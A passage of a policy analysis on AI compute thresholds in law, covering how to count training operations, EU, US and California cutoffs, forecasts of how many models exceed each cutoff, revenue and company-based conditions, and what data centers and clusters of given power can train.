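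Lawmakers should also include integer operations, which work on whole numbers, in the definition. SB 53 and the revoked US order count "integer or floating-point operations", whereas the AI Act counts only floating-point operations. Read literally, the European cutoff would exclude any part of training done with integers.

Erben and colleagues suggest, less convincingly, that the factor of 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16 for BitNet, an experimental kind of model that replaces most multiplications with additions. They get 0.16 by dividing 6 by BitNet's energy saving, which is about 38-fold. But the additions still take place, so the number of operations falls by much less, perhaps by half. A regulator that accepted 0.16 would therefore underestimate the compute used to train such models.

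**Repeated calculations.** To save memory, engineers often delete intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations to the usual six, an increase of a third. For a model that needs 8 × 10^24 operations by the formula, the chips would then perform nearly 1.1 × 10^25. The European Commission leaves out the repeated work, which is reasonable because that work adds nothing to the model. Developers who measure utilization from the chips' activity records will have to subtract the repeated operations.

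### The main cutoffs and the reasons for them

| Rule | Cutoff | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, assess risks, report serious incidents | In force |
| European Commission's guidelines | More than 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | Keep documentation, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of training data | Indicative, not binding |
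| US executive order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Report on training, security and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | Safety plan, audits, incident reports | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a report at release, report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |

Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues think lawmakers probably chose the number to capture the most advanced models at the time they drafted the law, in 2023. Bertuzzi (2026) calls the cutoff outdated in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

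The number no longer matches the definition, because the European Commission reads "most advanced" as a standard that rises as models improve, while 10^25 stays fixed until the Commission changes it. A model can therefore exceed the cutoff without being among the most advanced. Its developer may then argue that the presumption is wrong, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It can't rebut the presumption by citing its safety measures, because the Commission treats those as a way of managing the risk and not as proof that there is none.

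Erben and colleagues recommend raising the cutoff to 10^26. They argue that 10^25 would cover more models than officials could examine properly, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. But they accept that 10^25 may be reasonable if the aim is to cover a broader range of models. Their case for the higher number is mainly about the authority's workload, which matters less if developers only have to send a short notice.

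The Commission has been slow to decide whether to update the cutoff. A review was one of its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but in April Bertuzzi reported that it hadn't committed to an update. The AI Act amendments that took effect in July left the duties for general-purpose models in place, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

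The EU's 10^23 cutoff helps developers work out whether they have a general-purpose model. The AI Act's preamble suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. The European Commission wanted one number instead of two, so it estimated the compute used to train eight widely used models of roughly that size. The estimates run from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23, and most are between 10^23 and 2 × 10^23.

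The same eight models show why the number of parameters would have been a poor cutoff. The largest, with 3.8 billion parameters, took the least compute, because its developer trained it on only 3.3 trillion tokens. The smallest has 600 million parameters but took nearly twice as much compute, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

The cutoff depended on which models the Commission used as examples. An earlier draft set it at 10^22, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission says it later dropped several models below 10^23 from the draft's examples because academics and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research. That is a fair reason to exclude them, since the law is mainly about commercial products. The exclusion also shows that 10^23 reflects what companies were doing in 2025 rather than a point at which models become general.

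The cutoff is therefore only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 operations isn't general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a model trained with fewer than 10^23 is general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks well.

Pistillo and colleagues describe President Biden's order of October 2023 as setting the first compute threshold in actual use. Its cutoff of 10^26 operations was meant to apply only until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions. The order also set a lower cutoff of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

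The order did not explain how it arrived at 10^26 operations. No publicly known model had been trained with that many at the time, so the threshold excluded existing models and applied to the next generation. This is sensible for an early-warning system, because companies have time to prepare and officials start with few reports. But crossing the threshold is weak evidence that a model is dangerous, since nobody had yet tested a model trained with that much compute.

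Other lawmakers then adopted the same number. California used it in SB 1047 and again in SB 53. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a cutoff of 10^26 operations and a cost condition, and later amendments brought the law close to California's. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the cutoff to a government decree, which also sets it at 10^26.

A shared number is useful because a developer can do one calculation for several governments. But the later laws seem to have inherited 10^26 from an order that gave no reasons for it, so its popularity isn't evidence that it is the right cutoff. The laws also attach different duties to it. SB 53, for instance, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with large revenues.

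### Planned compute and the word "budget"

A law can apply to the compute a developer plans to use or to the compute it has used. "Training compute budget" refers to the planned amount, but "budget" has other meanings. For example, Erben and colleagues use "compute budget" for all the computing available to a customer on a rented cluster, whatever the customer uses it for.

The difference can be large. Suppose a company rents 10,000 H100 chips for 90 days at $1.80 an hour each and plans to use them for one training run of 8 × 10^24 operations, along with experiments and other work. Its budget could then mean any of the following:

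- $39 million, the rental bill
- 7.7 × 10^25 operations, the most the chips could do in that time at full speed
- 3.1 × 10^25 operations, the realistic maximum at 40 percent utilization
- 8 × 10^24 operations, the plan for the model

With a cutoff of 10^25, the company must report under the second and third meanings but not under the fourth. A law should avoid the word, or define it as the total number of operations the developer expects to use for a particular model, counted by the same rules that apply afterwards.

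A rule on planned compute lets the authority learn about a model before it exists. The AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the cutoff or learning that they will meet it. Because companies reserve chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the developer sends a notice that gives the number to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains the method. If the estimate is below the cutoff, the developer must keep monitoring the total until it finishes developing the model.

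That last duty matters when plans change. A developer might expect to use 9 × 10^24 operations, release the model, and decide six months later to add 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning. The Commission treats this as the same model, so the total becomes 1.1 × 10^25. The two weeks start when the developer knows that the extra training will take it over the line, which may be well before the training ends. (If another company does the extra training, a separate rule applies, which looks at whether it used more than a third of the original compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.)

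Erben and colleagues describe how a developer's estimate of training compute improves as training approaches. One to three months before training, the developer has a rough idea of the number of parameters and the amount of data. Small trial runs then make the estimate more reliable. The developer can be confident of the total when it commits the chips, a few days to two weeks before training starts. They recommend this last point as the trigger, though elsewhere in the study they place it three to four weeks before training, which would give more warning.

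With the shorter timing, the notice could arrive after training starts. If a company commits its chips ten days before the start and takes the full two weeks to notify the Commission, it does so four days into the run. The AI Act also requires notice "without delay", so a company that waited on purpose might be in breach. The Commission would still hear about the model months before release, because a large run typically takes two to six months. A government that wants to act before training starts should tie the deadline to the start date, for example by requiring notice at least 14 days before it.

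Early notice is also limited because there is no model to test yet. The developer can describe its chips, its schedule and the model's design, and perhaps forecast some test results. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that developers report once when they commit the chips, more fully when training ends, and again when the model is final.

Compute already used is much easier to prove than planned compute. The developer has logs and invoices, and a cloud company may have its own records. To show that a developer broke a rule on planned compute, an authority has to establish what the developer's staff expected on a certain date, and plans do change for honest reasons. The European Commission's wording helps a little, because a developer must notify once it can reasonably foresee that it will probably reach the cutoff. Officials could then cite a reservation for far more chips than a run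 below the cutoff would need. But the reservation alone wouldn't be enough proof, as the company with 10,000 chips shows.

California's SB 53 combines the two approaches in its definitions. It covers a developer that has started training a model and has used, *or intends to use*, more than 10^26 operations. A developer that plans to exceed the cutoff is therefore covered before its run reaches it. However, the law's basic report on a new model is due only at release, so including planned compute gives the state no comparable early notice.

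The two kinds of rule work well together. A developer can give notice based on its plan, then send the actual figure when training ends, with no penalty if an honest estimate was wrong. If the run stops below the cutoff, the developer should be able to withdraw the notice.

### Cutoffs in dollars

SB 1047's main test was 10^26 operations and $100 million. It set a second test for anyone who fine-tuned a model above those cutoffs, of at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million. Developers were to calculate the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. A company that owned its chips or got a discount would therefore use the same prices as everyone else, which avoids one problem with dollar cutoffs.

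A cost condition doesn't avoid the other problems. At 40 percent utilization and $1.80 per chip-hour, a run of exactly 10^26 operations on H100 chips in 16-bit arithmetic takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs $126 million. The chips are twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so the same run costs about $63 million. The two models would have the same training compute and probably similar abilities, but only one would meet the cost condition. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million lies between the two costs.

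Prices then move the line further every year. If the computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, as in the estimate that Heim and Koessler cite, the $100 million that bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024 buys roughly

- 2.8 × 10^26 operations in 2026
- 5.3 × 10^26 in 2028
- 1.0 × 10^27 in 2030

So within six years the cutoff would have risen about sevenfold without any vote or public decision. SB 1047 would have made the drift slightly worse by adjusting the dollar amounts for consumer price inflation. At 3 percent a year, $100 million becomes about $120 million over the same period, even though computing keeps getting cheaper. Computing prices can also rise temporarily. If a chip shortage doubled the rental price, $100 million would buy half as much computing, and some models would be covered that would have been exempt a year earlier.

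Combining a dollar threshold with an operations threshold doesn't solve this. Once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, any model that costs more than $100 million has also used more than 10^26 operations. From then on, cost alone determines which models are covered if the law joins the two conditions with "and", as SB 1047 did, and the number of operations alone determines it if the law joins them with "or".

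A fixed number of operations becomes affordable to smaller companies over time, but a dollar cutoff still exempts them. This drift is useful if the law aims to spare companies that can't afford lawyers. It works poorly for a law about dangerous capabilities, because a model that costs $20 million to train in 2030 will be no safer than an equally capable one that cost $100 million in 2024.

Dollar cutoffs can be more useful for techniques that take little compute. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, so it can be far more capable than is typical for its training compute. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. But the amount of compute that $5 million buys also changes with prices, and a cutoff in operations could have served the same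 purpose.

A reporting law should set its main cutoff in operations and use a dollar amount only to exempt small developers. If lawmakers want a dollar cutoff, they should specify the chip, the arithmetic format, the utilization and the date of the price, and adjust the cutoff each year for changes in the price of computing rather than consumer prices.

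## Counting the developers a compute cutoff captures

The best public count of large AI models comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks how developers train them. By mid-2025 it had found 33 models, from 12 developers, trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the EU's cutoff. Only two of the models appeared to exceed 10^26 FLOP, California's cutoff. Both model counts are almost certainly higher now, and both rest mainly on estimates because developers rarely publish how much compute they used.

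### Models and developers above each cutoff

Hundreds of models exceed 10^23 FLOP, the European Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) listed 127 models known to be above that level in October 2024 and another 94 that probably were. By May 2025 the total was at least 324, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* shows that American developers made over half of the models at this scale and Chinese developers about a quarter, with 45 from the EU and 41 from Britain. Many developers have released several of these models, so fewer companies than models would have to report.

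Three companies made 19 of the 33 models at the 10^25 cutoff. OpenAI made eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, Mistral, Inflection, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu made two each, and ByteDance, Nvidia, Huawei and the oil company Aramco made one each.

xAI's Grok-3, trained with about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, is clearly above a cutoff of 10^26. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is less certain, because Epoch AI estimates 1.5 × 10^26 but considers anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 likely. Some models for which Epoch AI gives no number, such as OpenAI's o3, could also be above the cutoff.

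### How much of the count is estimated

Only one of the 33 entries, the one for Inflection-2, has a compute figure taken directly from the developer's announcement. Epoch AI rates that entry and eight others as high-precision, usually because the developer disclosed the number of parameters and the amount of training data. It rates 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no number, only a judgment, based on the model's performance and the developer's hardware, that the model must be above the cutoff.

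All 19 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are in the low-precision or speculative groups. Outsiders therefore know least about the companies whose reports a government would most want, which is a good argument for requiring them to report.

Epoch estimated the training compute of several of these models from their test scores. Using models whose compute is known, it fitted a curve relating compute to the score on each test, then read off the compute that matched the new model's score. When Epoch tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but its scores implied 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Errors of this size matter because many models are close to the threshold. Of the 25 models with a numerical estimate, 12 are at 2.2 × 10^25 or below, though Epoch had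 better evidence than test scores for some of these.

The list could also be too short. Epoch identified 22 more models that it believes are below 10^25, but it can't rule out that they are above it. The list may also count some training twice. It includes OpenAI's o1 separately from GPT-4o, although OpenAI probably built o1 by further training a model at least as good as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, a law that treats later training as part of the same model would count the two as one.

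### Kumar and Manning's forecast

In April 2025 Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many models would exceed each cutoff by the end of 2028. Their paper, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, starts with all the computing used for AI and then divides it among models:

1. **Total compute.** Past training runs suggested growth of 6.3 times a year, while a separate analysis of chip supply and data center construction suggested 3.4 times. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, so the growth rate is (3 × 3.4 + 6.3) ÷ 4, or about 4.1 times a year.
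2. **Share for training.** They assumed that 40 percent of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the two years after. The rest would go to answering users and running experiments.
3. **The largest run.** They let the biggest model of each year take between 5 and 50 percent of that year's training compute.
4. **Everyone else.** In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90 percent of training compute, and the next tenfold band down took about 9 percent. They assumed that this pattern would continue, and filled each band with models of random size until its compute ran out.

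In 2023, for example, the top band ran from 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^25 and contained about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, enough for six models of 2 × 10^25 or 24 models of 5 × 10^24. The result therefore depends a good deal on the random draw. Kumar and Manning ran the whole calculation 1,000 times. The table gives their median forecasts, with the 90 percent range in brackets.

| Cutoff | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
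|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, running total | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26, running total | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27, running total | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new models that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

A cutoff set relative to the largest run produces a more stable number of reports than a fixed cutoff. The last row looks much steadier than the others partly because it counts only one year's new models, but new models above 10^25 also increase. Subtracting each year's median from the next gives about 22 in 2025 and 48 in 2028.

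A simplified version of the calculation explains why. Suppose that the largest run takes 15 percent of a year's training compute and that the average model in the top band is 40 percent as large. (Both figures are invented.) If the band takes 90 percent of the compute, the number of models in it is

0.90 ÷ (0.15 × 0.40) = 15

Total compute doesn't appear in this calculation, so it can quadruple every year without changing the result. The result would change if companies divided the compute differently. If two or three of them came to do most of the training, the band would contain far fewer models. Epoch AI projects 3 to 56 notable models near the largest run in 2030, depending on the scenario, so an authority shouldn't assume there will be 15.

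Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90 percent range. That was a fairly easy test, because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023. They also estimated 23 models above 10^25 for the end of 2024, when the actual count was 24, but they had set the size of that year's largest model by hand. The database they used leaves out obscure models, so their median estimates are probably somewhat low.

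### The forecast against late 2026

The forecast can only be compared with late 2026 indirectly, since Epoch's list of named models stops in mid-2025. During 2024, developers announced about two models a month above 10^25, according to Epoch AI. In early 2025 the rate was closer to three. If one of those rates had continued for the 18 months to the end of 2026, the total would now be

33 + (18 × 2) = 69

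or

33 + (18 × 3) = 87

Kumar and Manning's median of 77 is between the two. This is at best mild support for the forecast, because it assumes that the pace of releases held steady.

In August 2026 the European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act to developers of the most advanced models, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that by October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Epoch's 12 developers had an average of 2.75 models each. At that ratio, 77 models would come from 28 developers, which is close to the number of companies that replied. But the Commission hasn't named the companies, and some of them may have no model above 10^25.

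There is less evidence for a cutoff of 10^26. Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80, whereas Kumar and Manning expected 24. The two forecasts agree fairly well, but they use the same database and so could share its errors. Leading models now use roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That fits the forecast of up to five models above 10^27 by the end of this year, and means the mid-2025 count of two models above 10^26 is well out of date.

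An official planning staffing today could reasonably assume 70 to 90 models above 10^25 FLOP worldwide, from perhaps 30 companies. Fewer would have full duties in the EU. The AI Act doesn't cover models available only elsewhere, such as in China, and Arab48 notes that models released before August 2025 have a transition period, which applies to nearly every model on Epoch's list.

### Adding a revenue condition

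Some laws add a revenue condition to narrow the group. California's SB 53 applies its basic reporting duties to every developer above 10^26 but reserves the fuller ones for "large frontier developers". These are developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, according to the California Department of Technology. Only they must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also reserves its fuller duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue.

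The $500 million figure looks like the result of bargaining. A California Assembly committee first added a $100 million revenue condition to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. A later Assembly analysis lists the increase to $500 million among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns.

The condition mostly removes start-ups with large training budgets, because money from investors isn't revenue. At the rental price used earlier, a model of 3 × 10^26 operations costs about $380 million to train, and a well-funded start-up could pay for that before it had any customers. If it then began selling in January 2027 and took in $900 million that year, the fuller duties would not start until January 2028.

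It also removes most academic groups, though this makes little practical difference, since no university appears on Epoch's list even at 10^25. It might not exempt the universities most able to train a large model, because a big university with several hospitals can take in far more than $500 million a year.

The revenue condition also exempts a third kind of firm, independent open-weight developers, which may earn little from their models because anyone can download them. It doesn't exempt open-weight developers inside large companies. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B are free to download, but both companies have revenue far above the threshold.

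Revenue is easy to check and known in advance, so a developer can tell every January whether it is covered. But revenue measures whether a company can afford the paperwork, and a start-up's lack of customers doesn't make its model safer. Exempting low-revenue developers is hardest to defend when they release open weights, because they can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

EconoTimes reports that on November 30, 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to a proposed cutoff of 10^25, about a hundredth of the compute behind leading models, because rich companies can absorb fixed costs more easily than small ones. This is a reasonable worry if the law requires audits or months of testing. But a short notice would add little to the cost of training even a 10^25 model, which is already millions of dollars. It therefore makes sense to add a revenue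 condition to the expensive duties, but every developer above the compute cutoff should have to report. SB 53 comes close to this.

California's choices may spread; New York and Illinois have already passed similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

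### Regulating companies instead of models

A law could also apply its cutoff to the company instead of the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Such a law could, for instance, cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

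A law that covers the company, rather than each model it releases, has the advantage of applying between releases. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models that were still being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Huxiu's commentary argues that the AI Act might not apply in such a case, because its duties depend on a developer putting a model on the market. A company-level law would still apply, and regulators could also use it to ask about experiments, which don't count toward any model's training compute.

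Brundage and colleagues recommend auditing whole companies for a similar reason. They argue that risk comes from the way models, hardware and management interact, and that a model can do harm even if its developer never releases it. Ball and Ramakrishnan both contributed to that work, so it isn't a fully independent endorsement.

Counting would also be easier under a rule that applies to companies. If the number of models above 10^25 FLOP more than doubles between 2026 and 2028, as the forecast suggests, such a rule might cover only a few more companies, each filing one annual return.

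Research spending is harder to determine than revenue, because a company has some freedom in what it calls research and private firms don't have to publish the figure. The total compute a company uses in a year might be a better measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates this for five leading developers, divided into research, training and use, so outsiders can check whether a company's own figure is plausible.

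The most serious objection to a cutoff based on company size is that a small company could build a dangerous model and not be covered. As training methods improve, a firm that spends $50 million may soon be able to reproduce a model that cost a large company $1 billion.

Supporters of a company-based rule can reply that the biggest spenders usually reach a new ability first. Officials would learn of the ability from those firms' reports before smaller firms caught up, and could then ask the smaller firms about it directly. A compute cutoff may also miss the small firm's model. The reply is persuasive about firms that follow the leaders, but not about a small firm that discovers a cheaper method on its own. A rule based on company spending would also miss a start-up that puts most of its money into one huge training run, although a compute cutoff would cover it. A company-based rule therefore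 works better alongside a compute cutoff than in place of one.

### Five developers under four rules

The five developers below are invented, and the $1 billion cutoff for research spending is only an example.

| Developer | Largest model (FLOP) | Annual revenue | AI research spending | Over 10^25 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 and $500 million revenue | Over $1 billion research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
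| Large technology company | 8 × 10^26 | $90 billion | $12 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up without a product | 3 × 10^26 | None | $1.5 billion | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| University consortium, open weights | 2 × 10^25 | $30 million | $60 million | Yes | No | No | No |
| Retailer's AI subsidiary | 1.5 × 10^26 | $5 million ($20 billion with parent) | $400 million | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
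| Maker of 40 specialized models | 8 × 10^24 | $3 billion | $2 billion | No | No | No | Yes |

The revenue condition excludes the start-up, even though its model took twice as much compute as the subsidiary's. The start-up would still have the basic duties under SB 53. The subsidiary is covered only because the law adds its parent's revenue to its own $5 million.

The maker of specialized models trains 40 models with 8 × 10^24 operations each, or 3.2 × 10^26 in total. That is slightly more than the start-up uses, but no per-model compute cutoff captures it. A government can accept this gap if it is watching for the most capable models, since 40 narrow models are unlikely to match one large general one, but not if it wants to know who does large amounts of AI research.

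A law that covered any developer above either 10^26 operations or $1 billion in research spending would reach every developer here except the consortium. Leaving out the consortium is defensible because its model used about a fiftieth of the training compute of today's leading models. If officials want to know about powerful models that anyone can download, they could set a lower cutoff of 10^25 operations for open-weight models only, and require no more than a short notice.

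## How much training a 10 MW data center can do

A data center with 10 MW of IT load can train a model above the EU's cutoff of 10^25 FLOP in less than a month, if it is full of recent AI chips that all work on that model. The calculation has two steps. The first converts power into chips:

number of chips = IT load ÷ power per chip

The second converts chips into time, with 86,400 seconds in a day:

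days of training = training compute ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization × 86,400)

### From megawatts to days

The power per chip has to include the chip's share of the other equipment that counts as IT load, such as the ordinary processors and memory in each server and the network switches that connect the servers. Epoch AI estimates that, in a typical recent design, servers draw 1.53 times as much power as their AI chips, and all the IT equipment together draws 1.14 times as much as the servers.

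A server with eight H100 chips draws up to 10.2 kW, according to NVIDIA's *Electrical Specifications*. With the network added, each chip accounts for

10.2 kW ÷ 8 × 1.14 ≈ 1.45 kW

so 10 MW is enough for about 6,900 of them. At 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, they reach the EU cutoff in

10^25 ÷ (6,900 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 × 86,400) ≈ 42 days

The GB200 is a later chip. A standard block of 576, including the network, needs 1.2 MW, according to NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*. That is about 2.1 kW per chip, so 10 MW supports 4,800 chips. SemiAnalysis puts each chip's speed at 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, which cuts the time to 24 days. NVIDIA advertises twice that speed, but its figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips half the numbers because they are zero. Developers rarely use sparsity for training.

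The 40 percent utilization is an assumption. At 20 percent the GB200 run would take 48 days, and at 60 percent it would take 16.

The power needed for the newest chip, Rubin, is less certain. NVIDIA's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview* describes a site with about 250 MW of IT load and 110,592 chips, or 2.3 kW per chip. But that design relies on software that moves unused power between racks, and NVIDIA says a site used mostly for training may have to start with fewer racks. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* provides cooling for 227 kW per rack of 72 chips, or about 3.6 kW per chip when the network is included. The higher figure is the safer estimate for training. At 3.6 kW per chip, 10 MW supports about 2,800 Rubin chips.

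Rubin's advantage depends on the number format. NVIDIA lists 4 × 10^15 operations a second per Rubin chip in 16-bit arithmetic and 17.5 × 10^15 in 8-bit. At 3.6 kW per chip, a 10 MW site with Rubin chips would take slightly longer than one with GB200s to complete the same training run in 16-bit arithmetic, but half as long in 8-bit. The 8-bit figures matter more today because most of the largest training runs appear to use that format, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

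The table shows the number of days needed to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilization. Reaching 10^26, California's cutoff, takes ten times as long.

| IT load | H100, 16-bit | GB200, 16-bit | GB200, 8-bit | Rubin, 16-bit | Rubin, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 424 | 241 | 121 | 260 | 60 |
| 10 MW | 42 | 24 | 12 | 26 | 6 |
| 25 MW | 17 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 50 MW | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

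The 8-bit columns are probably optimistic. Using 8-bit numbers speeds up the chip's arithmetic but not its memory or network, so a real run would tend to achieve a smaller share of the chip's peak 8-bit speed.

All these figures are for IT load. If a law's 10 MW meant facility power, the 16-bit GB200 run would take 34 days instead of 24, assuming Epoch AI's estimate of a 1.4 PUE at peak load.

### Small sites can train large models

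A developer willing to train for 90 days needs much less than 10 MW to reach 10^25 FLOP. It could use 4.7 MW of H100s, 2.7 MW of GB200s in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 0.7 MW of Rubin chips in 8-bit. The Rubin site would be below Britain's 1 MW cutoff and the one proposed for the American energy survey. The EU's 500 kW cutoff would cover it, but a Rubin site just below 500 kW could finish the same run in about four months.

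Data centers can train much larger models while staying below American grid cutoffs. At a PUE of 1.36, a site with 54 MW of IT load is just below Texas's 75 MW cutoff. Using GB200s and 16-bit arithmetic, it could train a model above California's cutoff of 10^26 operations in about 45 days.

A 10 MW reporting cutoff is therefore too high to find every site that could train a 10^25 model. It works better for models like today's leading ones, at around 10^27 FLOP. To train one of those at a single site in 90 days, a developer would need about 270 MW of GB200s in 16-bit arithmetic or 66 MW of Rubin chips in 8-bit. (It could also spread the run over several smaller sites, and the power needed falls as chips improve.)

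Most data centers above 10 MW train no large models. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 such sites worldwide, which is probably too low. Epoch AI had found only 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. Even if each model had been trained at a separate site, at least nine in ten of these data centers would have trained none of them.

A government that uses a power cutoff to look for AI training should therefore ask operators how many AI chips they have, of what type, and how many are on the same network. A bank could answer "none" for its data center, and officials could concentrate on the data centers that do have AI chips.

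### Cutoffs on the speed of a cluster

A law can avoid the conversion from megawatts by setting its cutoff on computing speed. President Biden's 2023 order did this for clusters, which are groups of machines linked to work on one task. According to its text on GovInfo, owners had to report the existence, location and total computing power of any cluster in a single data center with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The order covered only clusters whose machines were linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, which left out large collections of servers that can't exchange data fast enough to train a model together.

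The Commerce Department proposed a permanent version in the Federal Register (2024). It kept the 10^20 cutoff but raised the network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data center. Companies would have reported every quarter on clusters they planned to acquire and on training runs above 10^26 operations they planned to conduct in the next six months. The department thought between zero and 15 companies were above the cutoffs. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or at least 333 hours per company, compared with about nine hours per respondent for the proposed energy survey. The proposal depended on the order, which has since been revoked.

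The order's two cutoffs imply a training time. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster exactly at the speed cutoff reaches the model cutoff in

10^26 ÷ (10^20 × 0.40 × 86,400) ≈ 29 days

A cluster a third as fast would need 87 days, an ordinary length for a large run, yet its owner wouldn't have to report it. The developer would still have to report the model. But the order also told the department to make American cloud companies report on foreign customers who trained models that could help with cyberattacks. Its interim test for such a model required both more than 10^26 operations and a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, so a foreign customer could have avoided being reported by renting a smaller cluster for longer.

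To find every site capable of a covered run, the speed cutoff has to be based on the longest run a developer would plausibly attempt. If that run lasts 180 days at 40 percent utilization, reaching 10^26 operations requires a peak speed of about 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second, less than a sixth of the order's figure.

A chip's theoretical maximum depends on the number format, which neither text specifies. The table shows the IT load a cluster needs to reach 10^20 operations per second without sparsity.

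| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 147 MW | 73 MW | Not supported |
| GB200 | 83 MW | 42 MW | 21 MW |
| Rubin | 90 MW | 21 MW | 10 MW |

The same legal limit could therefore mean 147 MW or 10 MW. The phrase "for training AI" narrows the choice a little, since developers have mostly used 4-bit arithmetic to run finished models, but NVIDIA now lists a 4-bit training speed for Rubin. The department's proposal did exclude sparsity, which could otherwise have changed the result by a factor of two.

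Chip designers also don't improve every number format equally. The GB300, an update of the GB200, has the same 16-bit speed but is 50 percent faster in 4-bit arithmetic without sparsity. Its speed in 8-bit integer arithmetic is a thirtieth of the GB200's, according to NVIDIA's figures. An owner who replaced GB200s with GB300s could therefore report a faster cluster, a slower one or no change, depending on the format used.

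*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, contains a partial solution. It multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. For the H100 this gives

989 trillion × 16 bits ≈ 1,979 trillion × 8 bits ≈ 15,800 trillion

in either format. The GB200 also scores the same in 16-, 8- and 4-bit arithmetic. Rubin doesn't, because its 8-bit speed is more than four times its 16-bit speed, so it scores 64,000 trillion in one and 140,000 trillion in the other. A law that uses this measure should specify that the highest score counts. A cutoff equivalent to 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic would then correspond to 147 MW of H100s, 83 MW of GB200s or 41 MW of Rubin chips. The remaining differences reflect how much computing each chip does per megawatt.

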